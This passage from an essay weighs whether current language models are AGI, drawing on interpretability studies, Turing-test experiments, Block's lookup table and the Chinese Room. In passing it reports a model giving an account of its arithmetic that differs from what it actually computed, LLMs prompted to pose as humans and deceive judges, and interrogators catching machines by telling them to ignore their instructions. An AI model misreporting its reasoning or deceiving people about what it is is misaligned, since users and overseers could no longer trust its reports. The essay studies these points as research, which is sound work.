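Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone puts the odds that a new model is general at 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. The model then gets a high score on a benchmark. A general system would do so with probability 0.9, and a narrow one with probability 0.6, perhaps because its training data contained many similar problems. The ratio of these probabilities is 1.5, so the odds become 1.5 to 4, a probability of 27%. The increase is small because a narrow system could easily have got the same score.

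Now suppose that the testers write new tasks, unlike anything in the training data, and the model scores just as well. A narrow system would do that with probability 0.1, say. The ratio rises to 9, the odds to 9 to 4, and the probability to 69%. The new tasks are stronger evidence because they are harder to pass without general ability, even if they are no harder for a general system.

The same calculation works for the fact that nobody can explain the model.

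| Evidence | Probability if general | Probability if narrow | Estimate moves from 20% to |
|---|---|---|---|
| High score on familiar tasks | 0.9 | 0.6 | 27% |
| High score on new tasks | 0.9 | 0.1 | 69% |
| Nobody can explain the model, which is equally likely either way | 0.95 | 0.95 | 20% |
| Nobody can explain the model, if Deutsch is right that theory must come first | 0.05 | 0.95 | 1.3% |
| Nobody can explain the model, if narrow systems are usually easy to explain | 0.95 | 0.3 | 44% |

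For large neural networks, the two probabilities are most plausibly equal. Engineers cannot fully explain networks that play Go or keep a car in its lane, and nobody thinks those networks are general. A general system made by the same method would very likely be just as hard to explain. If so, the ratio is 1, and the lack of an explanation does not change the estimate.

Someone who thinks our inability to explain a model is strong evidence against its being AGI has to defend a number like 0.05, meaning that unexplained systems are hardly ever general. This restates the argument's third premise, and evolution and the history of machine addition are reasons to raise the number. Someone who treats the same ignorance as evidence for AGI has to assume that narrow systems are usually easy to explain, which was reasonable for the hand-written programs of 2001 but is a poor assumption now.

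Not knowing how a system works does still leave rival explanations for a high score. The score might come from a general ability, practice on similar problems, a flaw in the benchmark, or help from the harness. If researchers could follow how the model reached its answers, they might be able to rule some of these out, and the 0.6 in the first row would move towards 0 or 1. Without that, the 0.6 remains a guess, and the sceptic can fairly remain unconvinced until somebody tests the model on problems that practice would not help it solve.

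## What is known about how current models work, and would it settle the question?

Some critics instead think that we know how LLMs work, and that for this reason nobody should credit them with intelligence. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a Nature essay by Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), claimed human-level intelligence for current models based on what they can do. In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to the same journal, Vannacci (2026) replied that the essay treated both people and LLMs as black boxes to be judged by their outputs, although only people are black boxes. Nobody fully understands how a human mind produces behaviour, so intelligence is the only explanation available. But engineers built LLMs to predict tokens (words or pieces of words) by statistical optimisation, and Vannacci thinks this "known generative mechanism" is enough to explain what they do.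 He does not rule out AGI, but he would want evidence that a system's behaviour "cannot be fully accounted for" by its known mechanism.

Combined with the argument from ignorance, this argument leaves a machine no way to succeed, whether or not anyone can explain how it works. Different people make the two arguments, so they aren't necessarily contradicting themselves, but they do seem to disagree about whether anyone knows how an LLM works. Both sides are partly right, because "how it works" can refer to different things.

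### Objective, procedure and arithmetic

The neuroscientist David Marr proposed in 1982 that a full explanation of any information-processing system has three levels: the problem it solves, the procedure it uses, and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) borrows his example of bird flight, which can be explained by the aerodynamic lift that wings generate or by feathers, muscles and bones. A schoolchild and a pocket calculator both solve the problem of addition, but with different procedures and very different parts.

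An LLM can be described in roughly the same way, with the training objective in place of the problem.

| Level | What it is in an LLM | The objection aimed at it |
|---|---|---|
| Training objective | Predicting the next token and, in later training, giving answers that earn a reward | "It only predicts the next word." |
| Learned procedure | The steps by which the trained network gets from a prompt to an answer | "It uses shortcuts and has no model of the world." |
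| Physical computation | Multiplications and additions on chips | "It is only arithmetic." |

Engineers know a model's training objective because they wrote it, and they can inspect the model's arithmetic number by number. They know far less about the procedure the model has learned. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of interpretability research, that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

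Vannacci's letter is about the objective. Tech Policy Press' *The Illusion of AGI or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, another reply to the Nature essay, describes an LLM at a lower level, as "a dense set of numerical rules". This is true, but it also applies to a weather forecast and a spreadsheet, so it cannot distinguish an intelligent program from an unintelligent one.

During training, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct one. In bits, the penalty is 1 for a probability of 0.5, about 0.15 for 0.9 and about 6.6 for 0.01. The penalty depends only on this probability, not on how the network arrived at it. After "36 + 59 =", a network can avoid a large penalty by recalling the sum or by calculating it.

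A model trained to predict one token at a time can still produce long passages that make sense as a whole. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) proves that if a testing program, up to some fixed size, can tell a model's passages from those in the training data, that program can be used to improve the model's next-token predictions. A model that has minimised its penalty must therefore produce passages that no such program can tell from the training data. Real training only approaches that minimum, and a perfect imitation of existing text need not contain any discoveries. But if the existing text contains long chains of correct reasoning, a good enough predictor has to produce those too.

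Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, object to the word "just". They imagine one model trained to answer questions about baseball and another trained to give baking advice. Both predict tokens, so token prediction cannot explain why the first can name who pitched no-hitters in the 1970s but gives poor advice on whisking an egg. They also ask why someone who reduces an LLM to a token predictor should not reduce it further, to a number cruncher. If the reason is that engineers optimised it for prediction, then it is also a question answerer, because engineers go on to optimise it for answering questions and giving advice. They compare this to Play-Doh, which began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy once the manufacturer started redesigning it for children.

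This shows that "only a predictor" is a poor description, although a system that answers questions could still be stupid. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) addresses the same objection with an experiment. The models' stated confidence and the length of their explanations shifted systematically as the experimenters changed one variable, and the pattern differed between models. All the models were predicting tokens, so no one could have predicted the pattern from that fact. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) makes the more general point that researchers fail to predict many capabilities from the objective, the training data and the design of the network.

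Whether a system meets Vannacci's condition for AGI therefore depends on which level of mechanism he means. If the known mechanism is the training objective, LLMs arguably meet the condition already, because the objective does not explain what they do in any detail. If the mechanism is the arithmetic, no program can ever meet the condition, just as none could baffle Bringsjord's ideal observer. A brain would also fail once neuroscientists could follow all its neurons. Vannacci could reply that we formed the concept of intelligence from human beings, so they qualify whatever explains them. That is reasonable, but then people qualify because of where the concept came from, not because their mechanism is unknown.

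A more modest version of his objection is stronger. Engineers trained LLMs on human writing, which could explain their fluent prose without intelligence, so that prose is weaker evidence of intelligence than it would be from a visiting alien. Whether training could also explain a correct answer to an unfamiliar problem without intelligence depends on the procedure the model learned, which researchers have begun to study directly.

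### How a model adds 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by Anthropic, adds two-digit numbers. A model's neurons are hard to interpret because each one takes part in many unrelated jobs, so the researchers trained a replacement network to approximate the model's internal activity with 30 million "features". Only a few features are active at any moment, and many respond to something a person can name, such as a number ending in 9. For a given prompt, the researchers drew a graph of which features drove which others. A graph of the replacement is only a hypothesis about the original model, so they tested it by turning groups of features up or down in the original and checking whether the output changed as the graph implied.

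Researchers found that the model used two parallel routes to add 36 and 59. One estimated the sum, adding something near 36 to something near 60 to get something near 92. The other worked out the last digit, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Combining the two results gives 95.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. This is the method taught in schools, but the tracing showed that the model had used the same two routes as before. Lindsey and his colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text and learned to do sums in a separate process, with nothing to make the two agree. So a model's account of its reasoning is not good evidence of how it reached an answer, which weakens any test of AGI that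 relies on such accounts.

Part of the procedure is a memorised table of one-digit sums, like the one most people know and the one the calculators in Yudkowsky's parable relied on. The model reused its table in different contexts. The feature for 6 + 9 also became active on a table of astronomical observations, where a measurement had begun at minute 6 and the earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so this one should end at minute 45. It appeared again in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to supply the year of publication, 1995. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for 9 + 9, the predicted year became 1998. We would not expect a program that only matched strings of words to reuse the same piece of arithmetic in such different contexts.

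Other traces showed intermediate steps. Given the start of a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated features for Texas and then answered Austin. It also used a shortcut alongside these two steps. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the model answered Sacramento. Although the model wrote one word at a time, the researchers found that in about half of the rhyming poems they examined, it had candidate rhymes active before it began the line, and these influenced how it composed the line.

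### A network that predicted orbits

A network can perform almost perfectly using a procedure that most people would find disappointing. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, simulated 10 million solar systems and wrote out the planets' positions as sequences of tokens. They trained a transformer, the type of network used in LLMs, to predict each next position. Its predictions for solar systems it had not seen had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

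In Newton's mechanics, the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of a planet and the sun determine where the planet goes next. The same quantities give the force on the planet, which is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. A network that had learned Newton's mechanics should need little further training to calculate that force. The researchers gave the network 1% of the true forces for our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. They then trained it on the forces in 10,000 solar systems and used a formula-searching program to find the law its predictions followed. The program found a different law for each of five samples, all of them nonsense. In one, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass and not on distance. A comparison model given the true masses, positions and velocities produced Newton's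 law every time.

Vafa and his colleagues defined the term "world model", which is rare in arguments about whether networks have one. They defined it as a set of possible states and a rule that assigns every input to one of them. In the board game Othello, the state is the position on the board, and many different sequences of moves lead to the same position. A network with this world model should treat two such sequences alike when it learns a new task, and should usually treat sequences that lead to different positions differently. The researchers tested this by training each network on many small artificial tasks in which the right answer depended only on the state, and seeing how it extrapolated.

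A transformer trained to predict Othello moves scored 0.70 out of 1 for treating equivalent games alike and 0.62 for telling different positions apart. The same network scored 0.71 and 0.84 without Othello training. The trained network nearly always proposed legal moves, but it seems to have tracked only as much of the board as it needed to do that. Another type of network, trained to reconstruct the board, often produced a wrong position that had the same legal moves as the real one.

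These results show that accurate predictions alone do not establish that a network has grasped what lies behind them, but they do not rule out that training on prediction can lead to a world model. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the failure partly to how Vafa's group had encoded positions. The group had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token, so the network had no initial information that neighbouring bins were close together in space, and it only partly learned this. Without an accurate map of space, it could not reliably calculate distances, let alone a force that depends on them.

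Liu and his colleagues supplied the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise to the training sequences so that small errors would not accumulate. Their network then learned to fit ellipses to the orbits, as Kepler had. When they also let it use only the most recent positions, it developed internal representations of force, as in Newton's theory. None of these changes gives the network the law of gravity, but people who already know the law have an advantage in guessing which changes will help.

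Kepler, whom both papers mention, is a problem for using the orbit test as a test of general intelligence. He predicted the planets' motions very accurately without knowing Newton's law of gravitation. He would probably have done badly on this test too, but nobody concludes that he lacked general intelligence.

### Words the model is ready to say

More recent work examines which of its own internal states a model can report. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) took their hypothesis from global workspace theory in neuroscience and looked for something similar in Claude. According to the theory, most of the brain's specialised processes run in isolation, and information becomes available for speech and deliberate reasoning only when it enters a shared space that many processes can read from.

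Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures what an internal state disposes the model to say. A transformer processes text in layers, and at each layer it holds a long list of numbers, h, for every token. The researchers calculated how much a small change in h at a given layer would change h at the last layer, both for that token and for later ones. They averaged the result over a thousand prompts:

J = average of ∂h(last layer) / ∂h(this layer)

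The averaging removes what is specific to any one sentence and leaves a general readiness to say certain words. Multiplying a state by J and then applying the model's usual conversion from numbers to vocabulary gives a ranked list of those words. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it counted, while the lens picked up "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer.

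The researchers then suppressed the representations that the lens had identified. The model still wrote fluently and parsed its input, but it did poorly at more complex internal reasoning. According to Anthropic's summary, it could still recall simple facts. The summary also reports that the representations serve many purposes. For example, once the representation of "France" is active, the model can use it to give the country's capital, currency or continent.

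This study is more relevant to the "general" in AGI than the addition study, because it describes a format that lets one piece of information serve many different tasks. The format only partly resembles the brain's workspace. Gurnee and colleagues point out that the brain's workspace is supposed to broadcast through recurrent loops, which a transformer lacks within a single pass, and that not all neuroscientists accept the theory even for people. They take no position on whether the model has any subjective experience. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026), who helped develop a version of the theory called the global neuronal workspace model, report in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that the study changed while they were writing their commentary, partly because of their questions. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, which is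 useful because Anthropic did the original work on its own product.

### How much these methods explain

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even those capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The Jacobian lens's output is mostly unreadable in the first third of a model's layers, and its basic form finds only concepts that correspond to a single token. In *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, a post about the tracing work, Anthropic wrote that "we don't understand how models do most of the things they do".

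The position had not changed fundamentally by November 2026, when Barez and colleagues published their survey. Building a replacement network for a model with 9 billion parameters can take thousands of hours of processor time, and they regard the largest models as out of reach for this method. They also warn that a replacement might produce the original's outputs through different steps, so researchers would be describing steps that the original never takes. Several explanations can fit the same behaviour, and a researcher's choice among them depends partly on the level of detail he or she wants. Researchers now know something about the procedure a large model has learned, contrary to critics who say that nobody knows anything about it, but Vannacci is wrong if he means that anyone knows the whole procedure.

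### What a complete explanation would decide

Even if researchers could follow every step by which Astra solves any problem, two people could still disagree about whether it is an AGI. For example, one reader of the addition study may think that a rough estimate combined with a memorised table falls short of understanding addition. Another may reply that the method gets the answer and works in astronomy as well as in sums. More detail about the circuit would not resolve this, because they disagree about what kind of circuit is good enough.

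A mechanism can count for or against AGI only if someone has said, ideally before looking, which mechanisms qualify. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) come closest to doing this in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*. They start from a view common among philosophers, that understanding something means grasping how its parts connect, and they distinguish three grades of understanding.

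On one account, a model has conceptual understanding of a thing if a single internal feature ties together many descriptions of it. One example is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. It responded to the bridge in several languages and in pictures, and was most active only for that bridge. It also affected the model's behaviour, since Claude claimed to be the bridge when researchers fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum. The next grade, understanding of the state of the world, requires a model to connect such features into facts and keep track of changes. The highest, principled understanding, requires it to replace a store of memorised facts with a compact circuit that generates them. This happens in "grokking", when a network that seemed only to have memorised its examples suddenly begins to solve new ones. Such networks typically become simpler inside as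 they do so.

Beckmann and Queloz conclude that LLMs have mechanisms of all three grades in places, mixed with cruder ones, so the useful question is which mechanism handles a particular task. As a criterion for AGI, their account has two limitations. They already knew many of the findings when they wrote it, so it is unsurprising that the findings fit. They also set no threshold for how many tasks the better mechanisms must handle, and nobody could count those tasks with present tools.

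People who deny that AGI has arrived usually say it requires some other mechanism, most often a world model. Vafa's definition makes it possible to test for one, at least where the true states are known. But the study compared networks with an ideal learner that knew the states and reported no human scores, so it does not show how far people would fall short of that ideal. Critics also have to specify which world model they require. Most people would fail if it had to include correct physics, and orbits and Othello are the wrong tests if it only has to be what lets a person get around a kitchen.

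Following systematic rules is another candidate criterion. Early cognitive scientists explained human problem-solving with programs that manipulate symbols. If a system must apply an explicit rule such as carrying the 1, Claude 3.5 Haiku did not meet the criterion when it added 36 and 59. Neither does a shopper who adds two prices by rounding both and correcting afterwards. It is also hard to establish what rules people follow, because behaviour that fits a rule can come from some other procedure. Two of the commentaries discussed in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) argue that an LLM may match what people do with language and still process it differently. But using a different procedure from ours does not by itself make a model unintelligent, unless intelligence means doing things our way. One of the commentators, Resnik, imagines aliens who learn to produce language by reading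 every text ever written, and whose brains we can examine. If their brains turned out to work differently from ours, few people would deny them intelligence on that ground alone.

Deutsch's criterion, the ability to create explanations, is probably the closest to what people admire in human thought, but it is also the hardest to apply to a network's internals. Deutsch himself says nobody knows how creativity works, so nobody can say what an interpretability researcher should look for. A complete map of Astra might contain the mechanism without anyone recognising it. We credit people with this ability based on their behaviour, because we see them produce explanations.

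Scientists have not shown that any of the three is a mechanism that people have and LLMs lack. A critic could still require one of them by definition, but could not justify this by saying that human intelligence is known to work that way.

No examiner can test a system on every task that people do, so any claim about its breadth extends to tasks that nobody has tried. A full explanation of how the system works would therefore also be valuable to someone who defines AGI by performance, because it would show how far to trust such a claim. For example, someone who knew that the orbit network kept no consistent record of masses and distances could have predicted that it would fail the test on forces before anyone ran it.

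## Can behaviour alone show that a machine is intelligent?

Most people who say that AGI has arrived are judging by what models do, and have never looked inside one. They consider behaviour enough because they judge other people in the same way. Turing gave the best-known defence of this approach.

### What Turing proposed

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, opened with the question "Can machines think?" but declined to define its terms, because defining them by ordinary usage would leave the answer to something like a Gallup poll, which he thought absurd. He replaced the question with a game. In its original version, a man and a woman sit in a separate room from an interrogator and answer questions in typed notes. The man tries to pass as the woman, and the woman tries to help the interrogator identify her. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether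 the interrogator would choose wrongly as often as before.

Turing predicted that by about the year 2000 an average interrogator would have no better than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. As *Who are you?* (2026) points out, this prediction was separate from the test itself, but it is the source of the figures in many accounts that say a machine passes if it fools 30% of its judges in five minutes.

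Turing probably did not intend his game as a definition of thinking, although the procedure is operational and both Brockman and Andrew Hodges, Turing's biographer, call it an operational definition. Turing acknowledged that the game might be unfair to machines, because a man can obviously think but would do very badly if he tried to pass as a machine. In a 1952 radio discussion, he said that he did not want to define thinking, and that his own question was not the same as whether machines think but was "near enough for our present purposes".

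Someone who relies on behaviour could be making any of three claims. The strongest is that intelligence is simply behaving in a certain way. A weaker claim is that intelligence is something else, but only an intelligent system could behave that way, so the behaviour proves intelligence. The weakest is that behaviour is defeasible evidence, which other facts can outweigh, as a fever is evidence of an infection. Turing's remarks fit the weakest claim best, though his followers have often made the others.

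### The test with real judges

In March 2025 two cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego announced that a machine had passed the Turing test. Jones and Bergen (2026) give the full results in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. They recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 participants from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. In each round, an interrogator typed messages to two witnesses on a split screen, one a person and the other a machine, for up to five minutes and then had to say which was the person. Each participant played four rounds as interrogator and four as the human witness.

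The researchers gave the LLMs one of two prompts. The plain prompt told the model that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human. It also included some recent news and facts about the game. The persona prompt added an instruction to act like an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. For comparison, the researchers included ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that picks out keywords such as "father" and returns a stock reply. The table gives the share of games in which the interrogator took the machine for the human.

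| Machine | Undergraduates, 5 minutes | Prolific, 5 minutes | Prolific, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona prompt | 69% | 76% | not tested |
| GPT-5, persona prompt | not tested | not tested | 59% |
| Llama 3.1, persona prompt | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5, plain prompt | 28% | 42% | not tested |
| Llama 3.1, plain prompt | 26% | 47% | not tested |
| GPT-4o, plain prompt | 17% | 25% | not tested |
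| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |

Across both groups, GPT-4.5 won 73% of its games with the persona prompt and 36% without it. A machine is usually said to pass if interrogators do no better than chance, but a study can produce that result just because it is too small to detect a difference. Llama won 45% of its 108 games with the undergraduates, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 36% to 55%. GPT-4.5's result with the persona prompt doesn't have this weakness, because its win rate was significantly above 50% in both groups.

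In the games against GPT-4.5 with a persona, an interrogator who always picked the witness that seemed less human as the human would have been right 73% of the time, so the model was not strictly indistinguishable from a person. Jones and Bergen reply that some real people also come across as more human than others.

The researchers ran the longer games because critics could say five minutes was too short. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5, which interrogators judged to be the human in 59% of games, only just significantly above chance. Even with nearly three times as many messages, interrogators could not reliably pick out the person.

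People did slightly better in some other versions of the test. *Who are you?* describes an earlier game in which more than 1.5 million players each chatted with one partner for two minutes. When the partner was a bot, they recognised it 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), participants correctly distinguished real group discussions from generated ones 61% of the time.

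Turing imagined interrogators asking about chess, sums and poetry. In Jones and Bergen's shorter games, interrogators tested knowledge or reasoning only 12% of the time and made small talk 61% of the time. They judged most accurately when they typed something bizarre or told the witness to ignore its instructions. Questions about human experiences were among the least useful, and the researchers suggest this is because training text contains so much about falling in love or feeling the wind on one's face. Ignorance was one of the best signs that a witness was human, so a very knowledgeable model has to give less knowledgeable answers to pass. Benjamin Bergen says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness".

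The effect of the persona prompt supports him. Adding a paragraph about slang doubled GPT-4.5's score without changing the model or making it more intelligent. Jones and Bergen fairly argue that every AI system needs some instructions. But the plain prompt had already told the model its goal, and the model could not work out for itself how to seem human. Either result on this test is therefore weak evidence about whether a system is an AGI.

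### The argument from parity

A better argument from behaviour would look at everything a system does. Chen and his three co-authors, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, made such an argument in their Nature essay of February 2026. They started from an informal definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do, and added that any exact threshold would be arbitrary. Their reasoning, written out, is roughly this:

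1. People credit one another with general intelligence because of what they say and do, without inspecting anyone's brain.
2. We should not demand more of a machine than of a person.
3. Current LLMs match what we accept from people, and often exceed it.
4. General intelligence is the best explanation of this evidence, so current LLMs have it.

The first line refers to what philosophers call the problem of other minds. Nobody can directly experience another person's thoughts, so everyone must infer them. Harnad (1991) observes in *Other Bodies, Other Minds* that in practice "we all use some form of Turing Test" on one another. The second line is a demand to judge machines by the same standard as people. It is attractive because people tend to raise the standard whenever a machine meets it.

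The essay sorts the evidence into three levels, as Erika Johnson explains in an article for the University of California, and does not name a decisive test. At the Turing-test level, a system has basic literacy and can hold an adequate conversation. At the expert level, it wins gold medals in olympiads, solves doctoral-level problems in several fields and reasons competently about creative and practical matters. At the superhuman level, it makes revolutionary scientific discoveries. Chen and colleagues held that the leading LLMs had reached the first two levels. They did not require the third, because very few people reach it. The mathematical proofs of autumn 2026, which came after the essay, might count towards the third level.

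Much of the essay replies to people who think that something essential is missing. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes several of these replies, and philosophers criticised most of them in the comments.

On embodiment, the essay notes that we would call an alien intelligent even if it had no body and spoke to us only by radio, and that Stephen Hawking interacted with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. Daniel Story objected that the essay defines AGI by what humans can do, then dismisses some of those things, such as controlling a body, as a human peculiarity. The alien might well be intelligent without being an AGI in the essay's sense. The authors could reply that moving a limb isn't a cognitive task, but planning a route through a crowded kitchen surely is. Story's objection at least shows that a definition based on "almost all cognitive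 tasks" needs to list which tasks count.

The essay concedes that LLMs do not form independent goals as people do, and compares them to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when asked. Will Conner objected that a generally intelligent system might have to form new goals in unfamiliar situations and pursue them as conditions change. The oracle shows that a system can be intelligent without doing so, but whether it can be generally intelligent depends on whether managing one's own goals counts as one of the cognitive tasks, and people do a great deal of it at work.

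Picking up an unfamiliar task is itself one of the things people can do, and someone who needed ten years to learn every new game would do badly in any job that keeps changing. A chess master who took ten years to reach a given level does play as well as one who took a single year, but this reply on learning efficiency leaves out the ability to learn new tasks. Elisa Freschi argued that babies learn a language from little speech while LLMs need an enormous amount of text, and that this gap suggests a different kind of learning altogether. David Duffy accepted the gap but doubted that it makes the two processes incomparable.

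The essay does not claim that anyone understands the models. Leon Bergen (not Benjamin Bergen, who produced the Turing test result) told Erika Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful" in building them. Sceptics use this lack of understanding to argue against AGI, but he accepts it and reaches the opposite conclusion.

The blog post *Turing cycles* mainly disputes the question. It argues that human-level intelligence is a "grab bag of abilities", so the answer is yes in one sense and no in another. This seems correct, and it makes the third line of the argument hard to assess as a whole. But even a system that matched people on every ability would face an older objection, that a mechanism without intelligence can produce good behaviour.

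### A machine that only looks things up

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, mentioned in passing in 1956 that a machine could pass Turing's test using only a stored table. The philosopher Ned Block developed the idea in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* in 1981. He began by making the test as strong as he could. Human judges are unreliable, because simple programs fool them and they may be biased against a machine with an odd style. So Block removed the judges and considered the claim that intelligence, meaning thought or reason rather than cleverness, is the capacity to respond sensibly to any series of remarks.

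English has a finite number of words, so people could type only finitely many different conversations in an hour. In Block's thought experiment, a large team with a vast grant lists every such conversation in which one party's remarks are sensible. To keep that party's replies consistent, the team might write down what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. The team then stores the list in a machine. When the interrogator types a remark, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. When the interrogator answers, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three lines, and so on.

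The machine Block imagines can respond sensibly to anything. Yet he says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because its programmers thought of every clever reply in advance. He compares it to a two-way radio, which also emits intelligent remarks that are not its own. He also describes a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. Anyone who learned of the method would stop thinking him a genius, although his moves would be just as good.

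Some people object that this would make every machine's intelligence merely its programmers'. Block replied that if engineers gave a machine general ways to learn and solve problems, its intelligence would be its own, just as a child's is its own and not its parents'. He also did not require a machine to work as we do, a point he made with Martians, much as Resnik did with aliens. His machine fails because of the particular way it produces its replies.

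*Behaviorism and psychologism* considers the reply that something about the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal process, shows that it lacks intelligence. One could also object that the machine stops responding after an hour. Block answers that the programmers could make a bigger table for any longer test. He is right, and a table that covered a hundred years would outlast anyone who talked to the machine, but no single table would be big enough for every test.

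The more common reply is that nobody could build the thing. Suppose a conversation is only 100 tokens long, about 75 English words, and each token comes from a vocabulary of 50,000. The number of possible sequences is

50,000¹⁰⁰ = (5 × 10⁴)¹⁰⁰ = 5¹⁰⁰ × 10⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁴⁷⁰.

Block's machine looks up its replies in a stored list of conversations. Most possible sequences of tokens are gibberish, which the machine could answer with a stock complaint, but leaving them out does not shorten the list enough. Even if only ten tokens made sense at each point, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ conversations of 100 tokens to store, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. So no LLM can be Block's machine, even though LLMs memorise many things.

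The philosopher Tim Maudlin, commenting at Daily Nous, thinks the table's size doesn't matter. He argues that because the table is an unintelligent system that could in principle produce the right behaviour, intelligence cannot be that behaviour. This leaves open how large such a system has to be, but Maudlin thinks LLMs show that an unintelligent system with mostly good outputs can fit inside the universe.

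Stuart Shieber, a computer scientist at Harvard, argued in 2007 that a limit on the machine's size does rescue the test if one asks for statistical rather than logical proof. An interrogator who chooses questions unpredictably will soon catch a machine that has stored replies for only some of the possible conversations. A machine with replies stored for 90% of them would have only about a 0.5% chance (0.9⁵⁰) of getting through 50 chosen at random. A machine that keeps passing can therefore almost certainly reply in nearly all of them. Nothing that fits in the universe can store that many replies, so the machine must be working them out.

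Maudlin is right about the definition, but in his claim about LLMs he assumes that they are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute. Block denied that his machine was intelligent because its programmers had thought of every reply beforehand. That reason does not apply to a system that has to compose its replies, so anyone who denies that LLMs are intelligent needs a different one.

Shieber's argument rules out a machine that retrieves stored answers, but some systems, such as the network that predicted orbits without Newton's law, compose answers by methods that work on common questions and fail on others. The argument also requires interrogators to choose at random from all possible conversations, and real interrogators don't. In Jones and Bergen's study, they mostly asked about hobbies and jobs. A five-minute chat is therefore a much weaker test than the argument requires.

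### The Chinese Room

Block also mentions a person who memorises replies in Chinese while understanding only English. The philosopher John Searle had published a more radical version in 1980, and it became the best-known objection to the idea that a program could think. In it, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He looks up the characters by their shapes, copies out the characters the rules specify and passes them back. The answers are so good that the people outside believe someone in the room understands Chinese, but the man does not understand a word.

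Searle argued that a computer running a program is in the man's position, because it manipulates symbols by their shape and can't get their meaning that way. His argument applies to every program, while Block objected to only one kind. Searle regarded the brain as a biological machine, so he accepted that machines can think, but he denied that a machine could think merely by running the right program.

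Most critics answer that the man is only one part of the system, like a processor in a computer, and that the whole system of man, rules and notes understands Chinese. Searle replied that if the man memorised the rulebook and worked outdoors, the whole system would be inside him and he would still not understand Chinese. His critics can say that the man would then be running a second system with its own understanding, which he could not report in English. That sounds peculiar, but Searle's premise that a man could memorise such a rulebook is peculiar too.

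Other critics suggested putting the program in a robot with cameras and arms, so that its symbols would connect to real things. Searle said the camera would only send the man more symbols. Critics also suggested that the program could simulate every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle answered that a man could do the same with water pipes and valves, and that the plumbing would not understand Chinese either.

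Searle's example relies on readers' intuition about a process that nobody could carry out. If a large model needs a trillion arithmetic operations per token, which is a reasonable figure, a man doing one per second would take about 32,000 years to produce one token. It is hard to be confident about what such a process would or would not understand. Searle could answer, as Maudlin does about the table, that speed and size are irrelevant in principle. They may be, but readers who find the example convincing are probably picturing a man with a thick book, and a system that simple could not answer the questions.

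One reply, close to the parity argument, is that we know other people understand Chinese only from their behaviour, so if a computer behaves equally well, we ought to say that it understands too. Searle replied that his question was what we attribute to people when we say they understand, not how we know that they do. He thought that what we attribute could not be mere symbol processing. His argument therefore does not challenge the ordinary practice of judging people by their behaviour. But if he is right, no program's performance could show that it understands, and someone who already agrees with him does not need to look at what Astra does to decide whether it understands.

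Searle's argument is about understanding, so it does not affect a definition of AGI that requires only performance. A room that translated contracts and diagnosed illnesses would do that work whether or not anything in it understood Chinese. Ali Hasan, commenting at Daily Nous, noted that the Nature essay does not answer Searle. It needs to do so only if it claims that LLMs understand, not just that they can do the tasks.

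### Real fruit and imitation fruit

Maudlin's second objection to the parity argument is stronger because it accepts the argument's method. He agrees that we infer intelligence from behaviour as its best explanation, but he says that such an inference has to use everything we know, including how a system came to exist. A shopper can tell at a glance that an apple grew on a tree. If she learned that many people had spent years making objects that look like apples, a glance would no longer be enough. When a person talks sensibly, we know that a brain much like our own produced the talk, whereas we know that a large team of engineers built an LLM to produce such talk. Another commenter asked Maudlin whether good enough results could ever persuade him by themselves, and he said they could not.

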